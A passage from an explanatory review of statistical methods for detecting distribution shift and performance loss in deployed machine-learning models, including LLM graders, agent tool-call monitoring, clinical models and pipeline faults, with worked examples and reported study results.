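In the simplest model, the scores are independent and follow one distribution before the change and another afterwards. But users react to earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given everything that came before it. For example, a user who rephrases a refused request may well receive a second refusal, so two refusals in a row are weaker evidence of a change than two refusals to different users. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, ask people to review answers or suspend a feature. The article is a discussion without experiments, so it does not show which statistic works best on real conversations.

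The score can also change because the grader has changed. Many operators use a second language model to grade the answers, and its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having this model grade, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since the answers stay the same, a lasting change in the model's grades relative to the human ones must come from the model.

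### Agents' tool calls and action rates

An agent is a system in which a language model acts in steps, for example by calling a search tool or editing a file. An operator could log how often the agent calls each tool, how long each step takes and how often calls fail. Robust baselines seem suited to such data, but no published 2026 study appears to have tested M-estimators or a median and MAD baseline on agents' tool calls or action rates.

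A few studies describe related methods. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that records an agent's actions, delays, tool success and retries, and uses a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) measures changes in tool use with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses percentile limits to flag agents that loop too often. On one set of programming tasks, 86% of the runs it flagged failed, but so did about 84% of all runs, so the alarms added little information.

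Robust scores do appear in related fields. *ContraLog* (2026) uses the median and MAD to score unusual entries in computer log files. *TrackShield* (2026) uses a rolling MAD to protect software that tracks objects in video. It limits masking by excluding frames with high anomaly scores from the baseline, and it sets a minimum spread.

Applying the same design to agents would require care, because their actions differ so much. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports the time between 65 actions of a programming agent. The median was 1.53 seconds and the 90th percentile 2.33, but the longest gap was 15.87 seconds because the agent was running a full software test suite. If we estimate the spread from the 90th percentile, assuming a normal distribution, that harmless step has a robust z-score of 23. An operator would therefore need a separate baseline for each tool, just as a request count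 needs separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

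## Whether an alarm means harm

An alarm shows that recent readings differ from the baseline, but the model may not be making more mistakes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) cites research that found only a weak correlation between changes in the inputs and falling accuracy. Operators without current labels still often treat such changes as a sign that accuracy is falling.

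### From a shift to a loss of accuracy

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* splits the change in a model's average loss into two parts. Let *Z*₀(*x*) be the model's average loss on input *x* before a shift and *Z*₁(*x*) its average loss afterwards. *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. Then

change in loss = (*E*₁[*Z*₀] − *E*₀[*Z*₀]) + *E*₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

The first part is the effect of different inputs, and the second is the effect of a change in the correct answers for the same inputs. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate.

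Suppose a clinic's model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%. The overall error rate rises from 9.5% to 14%, entirely because the mix of patients changed. If the model were wrong for 10% of patients in both groups, the same shift would not change the overall error rate. With the original error rates, a shift towards younger patients would lower it. A monitor of patients' ages could raise an alarm in all three cases.

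Now suppose a new treatment makes outcomes harder to predict, so that the model is wrong for 30% of older patients. The second part adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points, and the error rate reaches 20%. This further increase can't be detected from the patients' ages.

In simulations, detectors have flagged harmless shifts and missed harmful ones. In one simulation from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, the mean of a feature fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the model did not use that feature and it had no effect on the outcome. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two other tests flagged the shift anyway. In a simulation from Oda (2026), *What Changed?*, the inputs stayed the same while the rule for the correct answer changed. A detector that compared only inputs missed the change in every run. Without retraining, the model's accuracy was 60%, compared with 86% for a model retrained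 after each alarm from a monitor that used labels.

### A benchmark for the type of change

Oda's benchmark tests whether monitors can tell these two kinds of change apart. It has four families of synthetic data stream, each with 20,000 observations and ten random seeds. In two families, SEA and STAGGER, the rule that determines the correct answer changes halfway through. In the third, only the inputs change, and in the fourth, nothing changes.

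Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to guess whether an observation comes from the reference window or the test window. One classifier receives only the inputs, while the other also receives the correct answer. If *W* is the window, the monitor estimates the two terms on the right of

*I*(*W*; *X*, *Y*) = *I*(*W*; *X*) + *I*(*W*; *Y*|*X*)

where *I* measures how much information the variables give about the window. With equally likely windows, the total is at most ln 2, or 0.693. The first term measures the change in inputs. The second measures how much the correct answer adds once the classifier knows the input, so it is zero if the rule has not changed.

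Suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct answer flips for 30% of them. The inputs give no information about the window, so the first term is 0. For the affected 30%, the answer determines the window, so the second term is 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.21.

If the old and new inputs do not overlap at all, the inputs alone show which window an example came from. The answers then add no information, so the second term is zero even if the rule has changed. Oda's monitor therefore reports "incomparable" when the first term exceeds 90% of its maximum.

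The table compares this monitor with five others. ADWIN, DDM, EDDM and Page-Hinkley track a model's errors, while D3 trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. For the last column, Oda tuned each error-based detector on separate unchanged streams, looking for a setting with no false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, default settings | Missed changes, default settings | When adjusted for no false alarms |
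|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | still misses 60% of SEA changes |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | no such setting found |
| EDDM | 100% | not reported | no such setting found |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | misses all SEA changes |
| D3 | 0% | all SEA and STAGGER changes | already at zero |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | already at zero |

Even after adjustment, the error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Oda counts these as wrong diagnoses because an operator would normally respond by retraining. On those streams, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The alarms may still have reflected a real rise in errors. In the clinic example, errors rise because older patients are harder to predict, and a retrained model might make just as many errors on them. An operator therefore has to consider whether retraining would reduce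 errors, as well as whether errors have risen.

Oda's monitor gave the correct diagnosis in every run, but the evidence is limited. The monitor's inventor designed the benchmark, and all four families are synthetic. With no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses in 30, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9% and the true miss rate as high as 12%.

Oda also reimplemented WATCH, an existing monitor that tracks how poorly a model's predictions fit the data. WATCH detected the STAGGER changes after 34 to 51 observations, while Oda's monitor took 500 to 1,650 across the benchmark. But WATCH missed three of five SEA changes and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. The original WATCH might perform differently from Oda's version.

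Real changes may affect both the inputs and the rule. Oda also applied the monitor to INSECTS, a data set with five documented changes, and found that each one affected both. When both change strongly, the monitor reports only the change in the rule, so the operator must look at the two terms to see that the inputs changed too.

### Window size and choice of tool

The probability of detecting a shift depends on the size of the test window, but the harm it causes does not. Suppose the mean of an irrelevant feature rises by 0.1 standard deviations and the operator compares the test window with a very large reference window. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test of the mean detects the rise 17% of the time with 100 observations, 89% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. The model's accuracy is the same in all three cases. A very small p-value is strong evidence that a shift exists, but it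 does not measure the shift's effect on the model.

*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) notes that the same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can give different results in Evidently AI, NannyML and Alibi-Detect, because they may prepare the data, compute the statistic or set the significance level differently. Alibi-Detect returns only a yes or no for each comparison, with a standard significance level of 0.05. An operator who sees only this result cannot tell a large shift from a small one detected in a large window.

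*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tests Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD on aerial images, using the differences between image data sets as the shifts. Detection results and computing time varied between methods and between implementations. Computing time matters because a drone has little computing power to spare and a slow detector delays any response. To judge whether a detector's warnings are useful, an operator would also need to know how much accuracy the model loses on the same images and how often the detector raises false alarms on unshifted ones.

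### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Leest and colleagues estimate how a shift affects a model by reproducing the shift in older data with known labels. They first distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, the software that prepares the model's inputs, because the two can produce the same shift but affect the model differently.

Suppose a music service's model predicts that every user with no recent activity will cancel. Normally 20% of users are inactive and half of them cancel, compared with 5% of active users. Then the software fails to match half of the active users to their listening records and enters zero activity for them. Now 60% of users appear inactive, but only 20% of them cancel, so the model's precision has fallen from 50% to 20%. If the additional users had really stopped listening and behaved like other inactive users, precision would have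 stayed at 50%.

Importance weighting, a common way to estimate accuracy without new labels, gives more weight to old records that resemble the new inputs. In this example it would give more weight to users who really were inactive and estimate a precision of 50%, which is correct if the population changed but wrong if the fault occurred. Optimal transport, another method, pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old label. This suits a fault because a fault changes the recorded inputs but not the outcomes.

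Leest and colleagues used a model that predicts cancellations to demonstrate the problem. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
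| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, assuming no effect on the model was more accurate than either method. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately:

1. Record how the pipeline produced each input, for example whether it found the user's listening records and how old they were.
2. Compare these records between the reference window and the test window to find faults.
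3. Introduce the same faults into the labelled reference data, at the rate observed in the test window.
4. Reweight the reference data to match the current population, using only information that the faults have not affected.
5. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels. This gives an estimate of current performance.
6. Undo one fault, keep everything else the same and run the model again. The difference estimates the benefit of repairing that fault.

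The researchers added simulated faults to real data sets whose populations also differed between the two windows. The next table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the faults caused missing values.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public data sets | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
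| Music subscriptions | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, but not for the F1 score on loan defaults. The 6.8-point error for the music service is also large enough to hide a considerable loss of performance.

In a 12-week example with five simulated faults, Leest and colleagues show why the size of a shift is a poor guide to what needs repair. In week 6, the software failed to match many users to their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. A changed mapping of payment types did more harm. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity record would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

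The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled. Performance fell even without the simulated faults, and the cause is unknown. Reweighting old data is valid only if users with the same recorded characteristics still behave as before. If they have become more likely to cancel, the old labels do not reflect the change.

Most of the tests also assume that the operator has identified every fault correctly. In tests with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as the researchers left more of the faults unidentified. They did not test cases where an operator identifies the wrong fault.

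### Finding the affected subgroup

An average can hide harm to a minority, as the earlier examples of small shifts showed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a framework that searches for subgroups in which a model has become much worse. It compares labelled data from two settings, such as two hospitals, or from two periods.

SHIFT tests whether any large enough subgroup has lost more accuracy than is acceptable. An expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and the largest acceptable loss. The method tests separately for changes in inputs and changes in outcomes. It uses one part of the data to find a likely subgroup and the rest to test it. Testing on the same data would exaggerate the harm, because the search tends to pick groups that did badly by chance.

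If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, a second set of tests checks which variables could explain the loss. The logic of these tests is reversed, because a variable remains a possible explanation if the test fails to reject it. With little data, the test rejects few variables, so the operator may have a long list of candidates.

In one case study, researchers took a model for predicting hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves many disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the second hospital's patients. The main explanation for both types of change was the number of emergency visits. The researchers checked the records and found that the hospitals extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, changes in inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Retraining the model might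 have compensated for the error without revealing it.

In another case, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% of its accuracy when the researchers moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup of about half the people, for whom accuracy fell by 19.4%, and identified demographic variables as the likely explanation. The researchers then updated the model only for that subgroup and those variables. This gave an overall AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted update was better overall.

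### Late or missing labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software already emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in use. In their scheme, when a hospital detects a change in the data, it tests whether the model has got worse, looks for the affected subgroups and collects labels from them to recalibrate the model.

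They prefer this to a model that updates itself continuously, because such a model needs frequent labels and gives auditors no stable version to examine. It can also adapt to random variation and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Their proposal covers models that make predictions, such as risk scores, and excludes language models.

Besides the test for an intolerable fall in performance, they propose a second test that checks whether accuracy has dropped below a fixed minimum. This matters if the hospital resets its baseline. For example, if the hospital tolerates a fall of two points and resets the baseline every year, a model that loses 1.5 points a year will never fail the first test but will eventually fail the second.

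A third test checks for a change in the joint distribution of the inputs and a variable that records whether each prediction was correct. It can detect failures in a small group that don't show up in the average accuracy. However, the joint distribution also changes when only the distribution of the inputs changes, so this test can raise an alarm about a harmless shift.

All three tests need labels, often more than a hospital has. Suppose a model's accuracy was 90% before deployment and has fallen to 85%, but the hospital tolerates a fall of only two points. With 100 labelled patients and a false alarm rate of 5%, the first test detects the excessive fall only about a quarter of the time, even if the original 90% is known exactly. Detecting it 80% of the time requires nearly 800 labels. A result of "no significant loss" from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

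Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases the model is most uncertain about, because it is more likely to fail on them. This makes better use of a limited budget, but accuracy on those cases will usually be lower than overall accuracy, so the hospital has to correct for the selection before comparing the result with the baseline.

A larger budget cannot make a label available before it exists. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, detecting a changed rule took 2,300 observations instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000, it took 3,300. The delays did not affect detection of changes in the inputs. While waiting for labels, an operator can check the pipeline and estimate the effect of known faults, but cannot rule out a change in the correct answers.

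### After the alarm

Rao and colleagues, in their report for NIST, list detecting drift and falling performance among the barriers to effective monitoring. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how monitoring for drift should change when operators intervene more often. Each intervention changes the data the monitor receives afterwards.

Participants also said that monitoring methods and tools lacked trusted standards, and that it was often unclear what to measure. One explained that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build a shared monitoring platform. Another said that people largely ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The workshops drew more than 250 participants in April and May 2025, but they collected opinions and did not measure how often organisations have these problems.

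One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on such a finding. The studies above show why an operator should settle both questions in advance. A failed pipeline needs repair, whereas a change in the correct answers calls for new labels and usually a new model. An operator who responds to every alarm by retraining may train the next model on faulty data, and that model could then perform worse once somebody repairs the pipeline.
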